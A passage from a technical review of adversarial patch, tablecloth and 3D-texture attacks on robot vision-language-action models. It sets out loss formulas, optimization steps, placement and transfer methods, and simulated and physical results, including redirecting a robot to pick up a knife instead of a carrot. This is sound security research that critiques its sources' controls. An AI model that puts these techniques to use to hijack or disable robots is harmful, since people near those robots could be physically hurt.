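Here $p_{i,b}$ is the probability the network gives to bin *b* for number *i*, and $e_i$ is the farther end of the range on the same scale. The set *I* contains the numbers under attack, such as the three that move the gripper through space.

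UPA (untargeted position-aware attack) concerns only those three. If *a* is the demonstrated movement and *â* the movement under attack, the loss is

$$L_{\text{UPA}} = \mathbb{E}\left[0.8\,\cos(\hat{a}, a) + \frac{0.2}{\left\|\hat{a}-a\right\|}\right]$$

Lowering the first term turns the gripper away from the right direction, and lowering the second increases the distance between the two movements.

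The targeted manipulation attack (TMA) trains the patch to make the network output a particular action bin, much as Brown and colleagues trained a patch to make a classifier output the label "toaster". In most tests the target value was zero, which stops movement along the attacked axis.

### Making and placing the patch

The patch starts as random noise. The program takes a batch of six recorded images with their demonstrated actions, pastes in a distorted copy of the patch, computes the loss and updates the pixels. It makes 50 updates per batch, each with a new distortion, and runs through 2,000 batches. The distortion combines a random shear with a random rotation:

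$$T = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & h_y \\ h_x & 1 \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} \cos\theta & -\sin\theta \\ \sin\theta & \cos\theta \end{bmatrix}$$

The rotation θ probably goes up to 30 degrees and the shears $h_x$ and $h_y$ up to 0.2. The paper's supplement gives these limits the other way round, but a shear of 30 would stretch the patch beyond recognition. This is a narrow form of expectation over transformation because it doesn't vary distance, lighting, blur or printed colour.

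The patch covers 5% of the image, or about 50 by 50 pixels out of 224 by 224. Taowen Wang and colleagues tried sizes from 3% to 10% and found that larger patches caused more failures. They chose 5% as a compromise between effect and visibility.

A patch that hides the bowl would make almost any policy fail, whatever the patch's pattern. For each of the four LIBERO task groups, the team therefore chose one position where the patch covered neither the task's objects nor the robot. During testing, the patch stayed there without rotation or shear. It was still a digital overlay, so it would cover the gripper if the arm moved into that part of the image.

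### Simulated results

The target models were four versions of OpenVLA, each fine-tuned for one task group, with 500 trials per group. The team made one set of patches using the version for LIBERO's Long tasks and its simulated images, and another using the original OpenVLA and BridgeData V2, a collection of about 60,000 real-robot demonstrations. The paper calls the second set-up "physical", but the team tested these patches only in simulation too. The failure rates below are averages over the four groups, with each loss applied to the three movement numbers.

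| Patch | Made on simulated images | Made on real images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| Random noise | 28.3% | 28.3% |
| UMA (baseline) | 99.5% | 78.8% |
| UADA | 100% | 100% |
| UPA | 89.7% | 70.7% |
| TMA (stops movement) | 100% | 86.6% |

Random noise added only about 5 percentage points to the failure rate, so nearly all of the patches' effect came from their optimized patterns. The choice of loss mattered less than the paper's emphasis suggests. With patches made on simulated images, the baseline did about as well as UADA and better than UPA. UADA did better than the baseline when the patch was made with real images and a differently trained network.

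Patches made on simulated images caused over 99% of tasks to fail when they stopped movement along any single axis. Blocking rotation about one axis caused only 67.6% to fail, because tasks such as picking up a bowl hardly need that rotation.

When the target was nonzero, the output for the attacked axis differed from it by 0.05–0.13 on average. This is good control over one axis, but the paper reports task failures rather than where the arm ended up, so it does not show that TMA could send the arm to a chosen place.

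### The first test on a real arm

For the physical test, Taowen Wang and colleagues put a printed UADA patch in view of the single fixed webcam used with a UR10e industrial arm. The tasks included putting a carrot on a plate and turning a pot upright. Over 100 trials, the robot failed 43% of the time.

Some of those failures may have had nothing to do with the patch. The team tested only cases that the robot had completed without a patch, but a robot that succeeds once can fail on a second attempt, as Cowling's repeated runs showed. The UR10e study reports no repeat runs without a patch and no trials with a printed random patch, so we can't tell how many failures the optimized pattern caused.

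### Disrupting image embeddings

Losses such as UADA depend on OpenVLA's action bins. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, designed an attack that leaves actions out altogether. A VLA's image encoder divides the picture into small squares and turns each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that the language model can process together with the embeddings of the instruction's words. Their attack, EDPA (embedding disruption patch attack), tries to spoil these embeddings by increasing two quantities:

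$$L_{\text{patch}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp\left(\cos(p_i,p_i')/\tau\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp\left(\cos(p_i,p_j')/\tau\right)}$$

$$L_{\text{align}} = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left|\cos(p_i,w_j)-\cos(p_i',w_j)\right|$$

Here $p_i$ and $p_i'$ are the embeddings of square *i* without and with the patch, $w_j$ is the embedding of word *j*, and τ is a constant. Increasing the first term makes each square's patched embedding less similar to its original than other squares' embeddings are. Increasing the second term changes how closely each square matches each word. The attack weights the first term by 0.8 and the second by 0.2.

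"Model-agnostic" means that the same method works on any VLA with such an encoder. The attacker still needs the weights of the encoder, though not those of the rest of the network. Xu and colleagues also tested a weaker attacker who has only the public base model from which the target was fine-tuned. These are average failure rates over the four LIBERO groups:

| Patch | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
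|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 3% | 15% |
| Random noise | 47% | 14% | 19% |
| EDPA, made on the target's encoder | 100% | 65% | 46% |
| EDPA, made on the base model's encoder | 75% | 30% | 24% |

OpenVLA-OFT is a version of OpenVLA with an improved fine-tuning method and, in these tests, a wrist camera. Against π0, the patch from the base model did only about 5 points more damage than noise.

All these tests used digital overlays in simulation. For the two models with a wrist camera, Xu and colleagues optimized a separate patch for each view, so a single printed sheet could not reproduce the attack.

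The result for π0 also shows a limit of attacking embeddings, since a large change in the features does not necessarily produce a large change in the actions. π0 still completed over half of the tasks with EDPA patches in both views, while *DRIFT* made nearly all of them fail with a smaller patch in the wrist view alone.

Random-noise patches raised OpenVLA's failure rate by 21 percentage points here, compared with 5 in the earlier study, although both studies used the same patch size and task groups. Placement may be part of the reason, since Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their patches can sometimes cover important objects. A random-patch result from one study therefore cannot replace a missing control in another.

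Both teams noticed that their optimized patches looked like parts of a robot arm. Xu and colleagues suggest that the encoder has overfitted to robot arms, which take up much of the picture in most training images. EDPA's patterns fit this explanation because EDPA produces them without any information about actions. So far the evidence is only a visual resemblance. Pasting in an ordinary photograph of a gripper would be a simple test of the explanation.

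### Transfer to an unseen model

An attacker may not have the weights of the target model or even of its base model. Taowen Wang and colleagues tested their OpenVLA patches on LLaRA, a different VLA in a different simulator. Failure rates rose by 1 to 15 percentage points, but the test did not include a random patch for comparison.

Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, set out to make patches that transfer better. Their attack, UPA-RFAS, rests on the idea that different encoders represent the same picture in related ways. They fitted a linear map from the features of one VLA to those of another, and it explained about 65% of the variation. Suppose such a map *A* holds, with a leftover error that a patch can change by at most ε. If the patch moves the features of the attacker's model by Δz, it moves the target's features by Δg, where

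$$\left\|\Delta g\right\| \ge \sigma_{\min}(A)\left\|\Delta z\right\| - \varepsilon$$

σ_min(*A*) is the smallest factor by which the map stretches any direction. If it is close to zero, or if ε is large, the bound guarantees nothing. ε may well be large, because about a third of the variation is unexplained. Even if the features were guaranteed to shift, the task might still succeed, as EDPA's results on π0 show.

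The attack therefore moves the features of the attacker's own model as far as possible, using a loss similar to EDPA's first one. Lu and colleagues added three further parts:

- A term that draws the attention of important instruction words to the patch.
- A term that makes the patch's embedding resemble phrases such as "pick up" or "left", and differ from the actual instruction.
- Faint changes to the whole image during optimization that work against the patch, so that the final pattern has to overcome them.

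The table shows success rates with patches made using OpenVLA. In cells with two figures, the first is for patches made from simulated images and the second is for patches made from real images. Each figure comes from 400 trials in the LIBERO simulator.

| Target | No patch | Best earlier loss | UPA-RFAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all tasks | 98% | 41% / 65% | 6% / 40% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model per task group | 97% | 61% / 85% | 44% / 62% |
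| π0 | 92% | 89% / 89% | 86% / 84% |

The attack transfers well to OpenVLA-OFT, but that model is derived directly from the one used to make the patch. π0 has a different base model and different training data, and it lost only 6 to 8.5 points. Lu and colleagues report no random-patch comparison for these transfer tests. In Xu and colleagues' tests, π0 lost about 5 points from random noise alone, so the loss in Lu and colleagues' tests may have little to do with the optimized pattern.

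Most of the effect seems to come from the feature loss. With patches made on real images, removing this loss raised the success rate of the separately trained OpenVLA-OFT models from 61.5% to 85.75%. Removing any one of the other three parts raised it by only 0.75 to 2 points, which could easily be chance with 400 trials. Patch size had a much clearer effect, with success falling from 80% when the patch covered 3% of the image to 21% when it covered 10%.

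Lu and colleagues also tested the attack on a real robot in a qualitative demonstration with a few trials on three tasks, and the robot failed every time. This shows that the attack can transfer to a physical robot, but not how often it does.

Newer attacks use UPA-RFAS as a baseline. Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) note in *Hidden in Plain Sight* that VLA-Hijack, which Fu and colleagues posted in May 2026, also relies on patches transferring from a model the attacker has. DURA, the attack introduced in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, uses an image-generating diffusion model to produce patches that look like ordinary pictures, and it can work from the target's predicted actions alone. In that mode, its patches made 86% of OpenVLA's simulated tasks fail, compared with 39.5% for an unoptimized ordinary picture.

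### Seeing only the start of the movement

The attacks so far optimize the patch on images from complete runs of a task. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Xiaofei Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) assume that the attacker sees only the first 10 to 40 steps of a run that may last hundreds. A fixed patch then appears for the rest of the run. The attacker still needs the model's attention maps and the gradients for optimizing the patch.

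The program places the patch using attention maps, which show how strongly each word of the instruction draws on each part of the image. It takes the map from the last step the attacker has seen, keeps the highest value across all words at each position, and puts the patch on the square with the largest total. The patch measures 42 by 42 pixels, or 3.5% of the image.

One part of the loss shifts attention for the task's nouns, such as "bowl", away from its original location. The other is meant to bend the arm's path. For a path *r*(*t*), the curvature is

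$$\kappa(t) = \frac{\left\|r'(t)\times r''(t)\right\|}{\left\|r'(t)\right\|^{3}}$$

and it is high where the path turns sharply. The program tries 100 directions in which the gripper could continue, fits a smooth curve through the path so far and each continuation, and selects the direction with the sharpest bend. It then optimizes the patch to push the robot's movements in that direction.

Attack success here is simply the failure rate with the patch, averaged over the four LIBERO groups:

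| Steps seen by the attacker | Attention and curvature | UADA |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59% | 24% |
| 20 | 73% | 42% |
| 30 | 81% | 59% |
| 40 | 81% | 56% |

With 30 steps seen, removing the attention part of the loss reduced attack success to 64%, and removing the curvature part reduced it to 67%.

The comparison with UADA is less informative. Xiaofei Wang and colleagues gave each method 50 iterations to keep the comparison equal, while the original UADA used 2,000 iterations of 50 updates each. UADA's 12% failure rate on the Long tasks, with 10 steps seen, also looks odd, because Taowen Wang and colleagues had found that OpenVLA fails 46% of those tasks without any patch. The newer study may have left out runs that would have failed anyway, but it doesn't report a failure rate in simulation without a patch.

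A bigger problem is that the patch may work simply by hiding objects. It is placed where the model attends most, and those places are likely to include the objects the model has to handle. On the LIBERO Goal tasks, attention-based placement worked better than random placement, which is consistent with the patch covering the target. Testing a random pattern in the same place would show how much of the effect comes from covering objects, but the paper reports no such test.

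Timing also makes the scenario less realistic. The optimization took about 50 seconds on a high-end GPU. A real robot would keep moving during that time, and the attacker would then have to print the patch and place it.

The physical test used a ROKAE industrial arm with a camera above the workspace and an 18 cm printed patch. With the patch, success fell from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another, with 50 trials per task in each condition. These differences are too large to be due to chance, and unlike the UR10e test, this one included a baseline without a patch. However, the team mounted the print on a rigid support so that it roughly faced the camera, which avoids the slanted views at which many of Yuan and Zhang's patches failed. They also did not test an unoptimized print, so the unfamiliar board, rather than the optimized pattern, may have caused some of the failures.

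### A patch used as a tablecloth

On a real table, objects may sit on top of a printed pattern. *TRAP* includes a physical test of this setup on VLAs that produce an intermediate plan before they act. The plan can be a box around the object to grasp (GraspVLA), a path drawn through the image (MolmoAct) or a written subtask (InstructVLA).

The attack targets this plan. In a preliminary experiment without a patch, the team gave GraspVLA an instruction to pick up one object and a plan for picking up another. The model followed the plan in 94.2% of trials and the instruction in none. The team therefore optimized the patch to make the model produce the wrong plan and the matching actions.

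A trial counts as a success only if the robot completes the attacker's task, a much stricter standard than making the robot fail. In simulation, the attack succeeded in 75.8% of trials on GraspVLA, 48.1% on MolmoAct and 33.7% on InstructVLA. Random noise succeeded in at most 3.4% of trials, so the presence of a strange object does not by itself explain these results. A patch optimized only on the actions succeeded in 5.5% of trials on average.

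The attacker needs to know roughly what the user will ask for, because each patch redirects the robot from one particular task to another. Patches designed to work for several instructions relevant to the scene had success rates between 0.7% and 25%.

The physical tests used GraspVLA on a Franka arm with two fixed cameras. The instruction was to pick up a carrot, and the patch was meant to make the robot pick up a knife instead. The attackers calibrated the patch for the printer's colours and for the cameras' view of the table.

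| Printed patch | Size | Robot picked up the knife |
|---|---|---|
| Flat and uncovered | 20 × 20 cm | 5 of 15 trials |
| Tablecloth with objects on it, noisy pattern | 57 × 43 cm | 19 of 50 trials |
| Tablecloth with objects on it, smoother pattern resembling a picture | 57 × 43 cm | 17 of 50 trials |

With the uncovered patch, the wrong plan appeared at least once in 13 of the 15 trials, but the robot completed the attacker's task in only 5.

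The tablecloth did about as well as the uncovered patch, but it had six times the area, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the objects on top. In simulation, hiding 10% of a patch at the centre reduced attack success to 0% on GraspVLA, 2.8% on MolmoAct and 20% on InstructVLA. With 25% hidden, even at the edge, attack success did not exceed 17.1% on any model. The real tablecloth may have stayed effective because so much of it remained visible.

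*TRAP* also reports that the tablecloth kept working under different lighting and after the team moved, added or removed objects. It shows these tests only in pictures, without numbers of trials or successes, so the success rate is unknown. The same is true of a second physical task, in which the robot picked up scissors instead of a computer mouse.

The paper attributes some of the attack's failures to large arm movements, which made the camera images too different from those used to optimize the patch. It does not measure how much these movements reduced the attack's success. In other failures, GraspVLA drew its box around the patch and missed the knife. Both cameras were fixed in this test, so only the arm and the objects it moved could change the view.

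## A textured object that misleads a wrist camera

Lee and colleagues at KAIST in South Korea attacked a policy whose only camera moves with the gripper, unlike the fixed cameras in the *TRAP* tests. They posted the work in March 2026 and published it at ICRA, a robotics conference. They used a solid object with an adversarial texture instead of a flat patch, so its coloured surface is visible to a camera on any side.

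The main target was a simulated gripper in ManiSkill that floats freely, without an arm. Its policy passes the wrist image through a small encoder, ResNet-18, and outputs a movement. The policy had learned to approach a tomato soup can by reinforcement learning, not by copying demonstrations. The adversarial object was a mustard bottle elsewhere in the scene. The attacker knows the policy's weights and can change the bottle's colours but not its shape.

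A trial fails if the gripper does not reach the can, and it counts as redirected if the gripper goes to the bottle instead. All simulated trials began from arrangements in which the policy could reach the can without an attack.

### Viewpoints from the robot's own movements

Expectation over transformation (EOT) needs a collection of viewpoints to average over. Chen and colleagues got theirs by shifting and slanting a flat pattern at random. With a wrist camera, the relevant viewpoints depend on the attack itself, because a texture that pulls the gripper sideways also changes the next image. Lee and colleagues therefore collect viewpoints by running the policy with the current texture in the scene. They repeat the following steps 10,000 times:

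1. Set up four copies of the scene, with the gripper starting 25–80 cm from the bottle.
2. Run the policy for ten steps in each copy. At every step, the simulator renders the scene, a second renderer draws the bottle, and the program merges the two images with a mask.
3. Use each action to calculate a loss that is low if the gripper would point at the bottle and move close to it.
4. Calculate how the loss would respond to a change in each part of the texture, and average the result over the viewpoints from step 2.
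5. Change the texture slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and clip its colours to the valid range.

The second renderer is differentiable, which means it can calculate how each image pixel changes with the surface colour. Ordinary robot simulators cannot do this. The whole process took about five hours on one high-end consumer graphics card.

The gradient runs back through the policy and the bottle's renderer, but not through the robot's motion. The optimizer therefore cannot take into account that a movement now would give a better view of the bottle three steps later. Collecting new viewpoints in every round partly makes up for this, because the optimizer then trains the texture on views from the positions to which the texture has led the gripper. Ross and colleagues had used the same idea to train policies on the situations that the policies' own mistakes produce.

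The main part of the loss is the pose loss:

$$L_{\text{pose}} = 1-\frac{\mathbf{v}_{\text{ee}}\cdot\mathbf{v}_{\text{target}}}{\|\mathbf{v}_{\text{ee}}\|\,\|\mathbf{v}_{\text{target}}\|} + 0.1\,\|\mathbf{p}_{\text{adv}}-\mathbf{p}_{\text{next}}\|$$

Here $\mathbf{p}_{\text{next}}$ is the position to which the action would move the gripper, $\mathbf{v}_{\text{ee}}$ is the direction in which the gripper would then point, $\mathbf{p}_{\text{adv}}$ is the bottle's position, and $\mathbf{v}_{\text{target}}$ is the direction from the gripper to the bottle. The first two terms add up to 0 if the gripper points straight at the bottle and 2 if it points directly away. The last term grows with the distance between them. If the program measures distance in metres, half a metre adds only 0.05, so the loss depends mostly on where the gripper points. A wrist camera looks roughly the same way as the gripper,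 so pointing the gripper at the bottle also keeps the bottle in view.

A second loss uses a saliency map, which estimates how strongly each region of the image influences the policy's action. This loss falls when average saliency rises over the bottle and drops over the can. With both losses, the texture redirected 80.4% of trials, compared with 78.1% for the pose loss alone and 73.8% for the saliency loss alone. The saliency loss therefore adds little to the pose loss, but it works surprisingly well by itself, given that it contains no information about where the gripper should go. This policy has only learned to approach a target, so making the bottle more salient may be enough to make the policy approach it.

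### Coarse colours first, fine detail later

As with a flat patch, fine detail disappears with distance. Each repeat of a stripe pattern must span at least two pixels to be visible, so the finest stripes that the example camera from earlier can see repeat every 2.5 mm at 25 cm and every 8 mm at 80 cm.

The same limit applies to optimization. A distant pixel blends the colours of many neighbouring points on the texture, so its gradient pushes them all the same way. Distant views can therefore change only the broad areas of colour, while close views can also create detail within them.

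In *Full-Distance Evasion of Pedestrian Detectors in the Physical World*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024) designed printed patterns to hide a person from a detector at distances of up to about 40 metres. Patterns that worked close up did poorly far away, and vice versa, probably because the two distances needed different broad colours. The researchers therefore optimized mainly on distant images first, then mainly on close ones, with a penalty for changing the broad colours in the second stage.

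Lee and colleagues use five stages and rely on the order alone, without such a penalty. If their sampling covers the full range of 25–80 cm, the average starting distance falls from about 72 cm in the first stage to about 33 cm in the last. They compared this coarse-to-fine schedule with two alternatives:

| Schedule | Redirected to the bottle | Failed to reach the can |
|---|---|---|
| Distant views first, close views last | 80.4% | 81.8% |
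| All distances mixed throughout | 73.7% | 75.4% |
| Close views first, distant views last | 67.0% | 69.4% |

In the reversed schedule, the distant views blurred the detail that the close views had created. The paper gives one result per schedule, so we don't know how much the figures would vary with a different random starting texture. The 13-point gap between the two orders is probably too large to be luck, but that is less clear for the 7-point gain over mixing.

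### The flat patch at different angles

To find out how much the solid shape helps, the team also optimized a flat patch on the top of a thin box, using the same rendering and optimization set-up. They ran 500 trials for each range of viewing angles, where 0° means the camera faces the patch head-on.

| Viewing angle | Flat patch, redirected | Solid object, redirected | Flat patch, failed | Solid object, failed |
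|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10° | 73.0% | 78.0% | 77.0% | 79.0% |
| 10–20° | 61.4% | 74.0% | 74.4% | 80.0% |
| 20–30° | 54.8% | 62.0% | 66.8% | 77.0% |
| 30–40° | 46.4% | 64.0% | 65.0% | 74.0% |
| 40–50° | 31.0% | 60.0% | 56.6% | 70.0% |
| 50–60° | 27.0% | 51.0% | 51.8% | 62.0% |
| 60–70° | 15.0% | 40.0% | 48.8% | 55.0% |
| 70–90° | 10.6% | 34.2% | 44.2% | 56.6% |

The flat patch and the solid object work about equally well when seen nearly head-on. At the steepest angles, the solid object redirects the gripper about three times as often as the patch. At 80° from head-on, a flat patch's projected area is only about a sixth of its full area, while a bottle still shows a full side.

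Steep views cause problems beyond foreshortening. The solid object also loses more than half of its effect between the first row and the last, even though its outline does not shrink in the same way. The paper does not investigate why.

The advantage is much smaller in the failure columns. At 70–90°, 44.2% of trials with the flat patch failed, but the gripper went to the patch in only 10.6%. So in about a third of these trials, it reached neither object. The paper doesn't report a test with a plain box in the same place, which would show whether the pattern caused these failures.

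Even so, the flat patch did better at steep angles than the printed patches in Yuan and Zhang's close-up photographs, which almost never worked beyond 45°. Camera motion may be part of the reason. Unlike a photograph, a wrist camera that starts with a poor view of the patch may get a better one as the gripper moves.

### Recovery when the object leaves the view

Camera motion can also defeat an attack. The team optimized an untargeted texture to push the policy's actions as far as possible from normal and to reduce the can's saliency. It caused only 15.2% of trials to fail, compared with 81.8% for the targeted texture.

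Lee and colleagues attribute this to the policy's ability to recover by heading for the can again once the bottle leaves the camera's view. The targeted texture exploits the same closed loop, because each movement towards the bottle keeps it in view and makes it larger in the next image. The attack therefore continues until the gripper reaches the bottle.

Recovery may not account for the whole difference. The untargeted texture changed the policy's movement by an average of 0.04 per step (the paper gives no unit) and the targeted one by 0.45, even though only the untargeted texture was optimized to make that change large. The untargeted average could be low because the bottle was out of view most of the time, as the recovery explanation implies, or because the optimization failed to find a disruptive texture. Measuring the change only at steps when the bottle is visible would distinguish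 the two explanations.

*DRIFT* offers some indirect support for recovery. Its untargeted patch stayed at the same spot in the wrist image throughout each trial and made π0 fail nearly every task. But the policies and optimization methods differ, so visibility may not be the only reason for the stronger effect.

Starting distance also mattered, and in a direction that single images would not have predicted. These are the results for the targeted texture at the nearest and farthest starting positions:

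| Distance from gripper to bottle at the start | Average change in movement per step | Redirected |
|---|---|---|
| 25–36 cm | 0.53 | 61.6% |
| 69–80 cm | 0.35 | 97.4% |

The attack is weaker per step from far away, but it redirects many more trials. Small errors have more steps to add up during a longer approach. Each trial also ends after 60 steps, so a gripper that starts far away has less time to correct a detour. The time limit probably contributes, because the untargeted texture also caused the most failures from the farthest starting positions (34.4%).

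### Is it adversarial, or just a strange bottle?

The paper has no random-texture control, which matters because any unfamiliar pattern can easily disrupt some policies. In *One Patch, Many Policies*, for example, a random patch alone reduced the success rate of FastWAM, a world action model, from 95.5% to 62.25%.

The untargeted texture partly serves as the missing control, since it gave a bottle of the same shape an equally unfamiliar look. The gripper went to that bottle in about 1 of 2,500 trials. So neither the bottle's shape nor the presence of strange colours can explain why the targeted texture attracted the gripper so reliably.

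Another possibility is that the optimizer painted something resembling a soup can, and the policy mistook the bottle for the can. Brown and colleagues tested the equivalent idea for their toaster sticker by showing the classifier a picture of a real toaster. The matching test here would use a bottle painted by hand to look like the can.

Results with other shapes are mixed on whether an adversarial object works better when it is shaped like the target. Textures on a toy dog and a toy duck redirected 60.0% and 63.2% of trials, fewer than on the bottle, which is shaped more like the target can. But when the target was a cube, an adversarial cylinder redirected slightly more simulated trials than an adversarial cube did (75.4% and 72.8%).

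### Printed objects and a real robot

For the physical test, the team used a Fetch, a one-armed mobile robot, with a camera fitted to its wrist. They made a cube and a cylinder with printed textures optimized under randomly varied lighting. The robot's target was the soup can in setting A and a cube-shaped object in setting B. The team ran 30 trials per object in each setting, covering five starting positions for the gripper and six positions for the object. A trial counted as redirected if the gripper came within 10 cm of the adversarial object and was closer to it than to anything else.

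| Setting and object | Redirected, simulated | Redirected, real | Failed, simulated | Failed, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, cube | 71.6% | 18 of 30 | 80.6% | 22 of 30 |
| A, cylinder | 76.2% | 22 of 30 | 84.6% | 23 of 30 |
| B, cube | 72.8% | 15 of 30 | 83.0% | 18 of 30 |
| B, cylinder | 75.4% | 16 of 30 | 85.4% | 19 of 30 |

The printed objects redirected the robot in a total of 71 of 120 trials (59%), compared with an average of 74% in simulation. That is a modest drop, given that printing, a real camera and real shadows all change how the texture looks.

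The individual rows are much less certain. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) calculates that it takes about 100 real trials to measure a success rate to within ten percentage points. *Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption* (2026) applies the Wilson formula to robot tests of this size. By that formula, 15 successes in 30 trials are compatible with a true rate between 33% and 67%, so the apparent differences between cube and cylinder could easily be due to chance.

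The paper does not report how often the Fetch reached its target without an adversarial object in the scene, so some of the failures might have happened anyway. The redirected trials are better evidence, because poor performance alone would not be expected to send the robot to the attacker's object.

Lee and colleagues then made the conditions harder. Their percentages correspond to 30 trials per condition, except for one, 50.33%, which is impossible with 30 trials and presumably a misprint for 50%.

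| Condition | Redirected, A | Redirected, B | Failed, A | Failed, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial object moved during the trial | 14 | 12 | 18 | 15 |
| 40–70% of the object hidden | 13 | 11 | 17 | 15 |
| Dim light (three levels) | 15–16 | 14–15 | 20–21 | 18–19 |
| Bright light (two levels) | 16–17 | 15–16 | 22 | 20 |
| Changing light from an LED monitor | 11 | 10 | 15 | 15 |

Steady changes in brightness made little difference. Across all five levels and both settings, the objects redirected the policy in 155 of 300 trials (52%), and the difference from the original 59% could be chance. If the camera adjusted its exposure automatically, as the cameras in Cowling's experiment did, the policy may have received images of nearly normal brightness. Dimming had a slightly larger effect in the simulator, where the objects redirected the policy in 67.8% of trials in dim light and 77.0% in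 bright light, compared with 79.1% in normal light.

Changing light weakened the attack more, with only 21 of 60 trials redirected. The robot also failed in 50% of trials, compared with 67% under steady light. The changing light evidently disrupted the texture more than it disrupted the policy. A monitor lights one side of an object more than the other, and the colour of its light can vary during the trial. Automatic camera settings cannot fully correct for that.

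Covering much of the object also weakened the attack, but it still redirected 24 of 60 trials. The flat patches in the simulated *TRAP* tests tolerated far less covering. Solid objects may tolerate more because they always hide their own far side, so a texture optimized from many directions cannot depend on any one part being visible. More of the object may also have come into the moving camera's view as the gripper approached.

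### Other encoders and a second camera

An attacker without the target's weights would have to build the texture on another network. The team tested the texture made for the ResNet-18 policy on policies with three other image encoders:

| Encoder of the target policy | Redirected | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (used to make the texture) | 79.1% | 81.1% |
| ResNet-34 | 71.2% | 78.3% |
| VGG16 | 59.7% | 70.1% |
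| Inception-v3 | 56.7% | 70.3% |

This is much better transfer than *DRIFT* achieved from π0 to π0.5. Part of the reason may be that all four policies had to find the same soup can, so they may have learned to rely on similar visual cues. To exploit this, an attacker would have to know the robot's task well enough to train a substitute policy for it.

The texture also worked on a policy with two cameras, although the team had optimized it for one. It redirected the policy in 63.3% of trials and made 78.9% of trials fail. The two cameras were side by side and captured nearly the same scene, so this does not show what would happen if the second camera were fixed in the room.

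### From reaching a can to handling one

The policy in these tests only had to bring the gripper near an object, which on the Fetch meant within 10 cm. This wide margin makes a trial more likely to count as redirected, and the tests do not show that the gripper would grasp the adversarial object. But the margin also makes small errors less likely to disrupt this task than a precise one such as Tool Hang.

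The training method may matter even more for the result on recovery. Reinforcement learning lets a policy practise from the positions its own mistakes lead to, and a policy trained by behaviour cloning may lack that practice. An untargeted texture that made only 15% of trials fail here might therefore make a cloned policy fail more often, even if the texture soon left the camera's view.

Most of the policies in earlier sections also have a scene camera, which could show the robot where the can really is, but recent tests suggest that this may not help much. In *Selective Cross-View Consistency for World Action Models* (2026), the world action model Cosmos Policy completed 140 of 180 ordinary tasks with its scene camera masked, but only 37 of 180 with its wrist camera masked. A version of π0.5 was unaffected by the loss of the scene camera and failed completely without the wrist camera. Such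 policies could be vulnerable to an object that misleads the wrist camera, but masking a camera does not show that a misleading object could steer the robot.

The closest test on larger policies is in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, which put a textured sphere of 3 cm radius near the two-armed Aloha robot. The attack program changed all the colours slightly at random, ran the robot, ran it again with the opposite change, and kept adjusting the pattern in whichever direction did more harm, without using gradients from the models. In simulation, the sphere reduced the average success rates of π0 and RDT by 31–40 percentage points. On the real robot, π0's success rate fell from 60.2% to 28.4% and RDT's from 43.2% to 17.6%.

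Keeping the object in view mattered for the sphere too. A sphere with a 5 cm radius worked less well than one with a 3 cm radius, because the larger sphere often extended beyond the edge of the image as the arms moved.

That study also lacks a random-texture control, but its weaker spheres are a rough substitute. A sphere optimized only to make the arms move jerkily reduced success by 8–12 points, so the presence of an odd ball probably explains no more than about a third of the full effect. The main sphere was optimized to cause failure and deviation from the normal path, with no specified destination. The study therefore shows that a textured object can make a VLA fail, but not that it can draw a VLA's gripper towards itself as the bottle did.

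## Repainting the object the robot must handle

Repainting the object that the robot must handle makes it easier to keep the pattern in view, because the task brings the gripper to that object. Two attacks on VLAs do this in simulated LIBERO tasks. *Tex3D* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes a separate texture for each task. *UniTexture* (Dai, Dai and colleagues, 2026), posted four months later, makes one texture that has to work across ten tasks. In both, the attacker knows the policy's weights and can change the object's colours, but not its shape, the instruction or the cameras.

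### Drawing one object with a second renderer

LIBERO runs on the physics simulator MuJoCo, which doesn't provide gradients for an object's colours. Jiawei Chen and colleagues work around this much as Lee and colleagues did for their decoy bottle. They render the scene in MuJoCo and only the target object in Nvdiffrast, a differentiable renderer, then merge the two images with a mask. After each update, they apply the new texture to the object in MuJoCo.

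This only works if both renderers agree on where the object is and how the light falls on it. For each corner point (vertex) $\tilde v_i$ of the object's surface, the program calculates a position in the image from three matrices:

$$v_{i,t}^{\text{clip}} = P_t\,V_t\,M_t\,\tilde v_i$$

$M_t$ places the object in the scene, $V_t$ converts that position to the camera's viewpoint, and $P_t$ projects it onto the image. The program also copies the ambient and directional light strengths and the object's reflectance from MuJoCo's settings.

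The full method made OpenVLA fail 88.1% of trials on average. The failure rate fell to 65.8% without the geometric alignment and to 76.8% without the lighting alignment. Drawing the entire scene in the second renderer gave a slightly lower failure rate (84.6%) and took about 25 seconds per optimization step instead of 7.

Switching renderers did little harm by itself. When Nvdiffrast drew the object in its original colours, OpenVLA's failure rate rose by at most 1.2 percentage points in any task group. The network's internal features may still change more than this suggests. *RefCloth* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which attacks VLAs with a patterned tablecloth in simulation, found that drawing a plain cloth with a differentiable renderer shifted OpenVLA-OFT's features by 16% on average. A bowl fills much less of the image than a tablecloth, so re-rendering it probably shifts the features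 less.

### Giving more weight to critical moments

A run lasts hundreds of steps, and an error during the grasp usually does more harm than one during a pause. *Tex3D* looks for critical moments by measuring how quickly the camera image changes. A separate pretrained encoder turns each image into features $f_t$, and the program computes their speed and the change in that speed:

$$v_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\left\|f_{t+1}-f_{t-1}\right\|, \qquad \alpha_t = \left|v_t - v_{t-1}\right|$$

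It rescales both to run from 0 to 1 over the whole trajectory. The criticality score $s_t$ is the larger of the two rescaled values, and a softmax turns the scores into weights:

$$s_t = \max(\hat v_t, \hat\alpha_t), \qquad w_t = \frac{\exp(s_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'}\exp(s_{t'}/\tau)}$$

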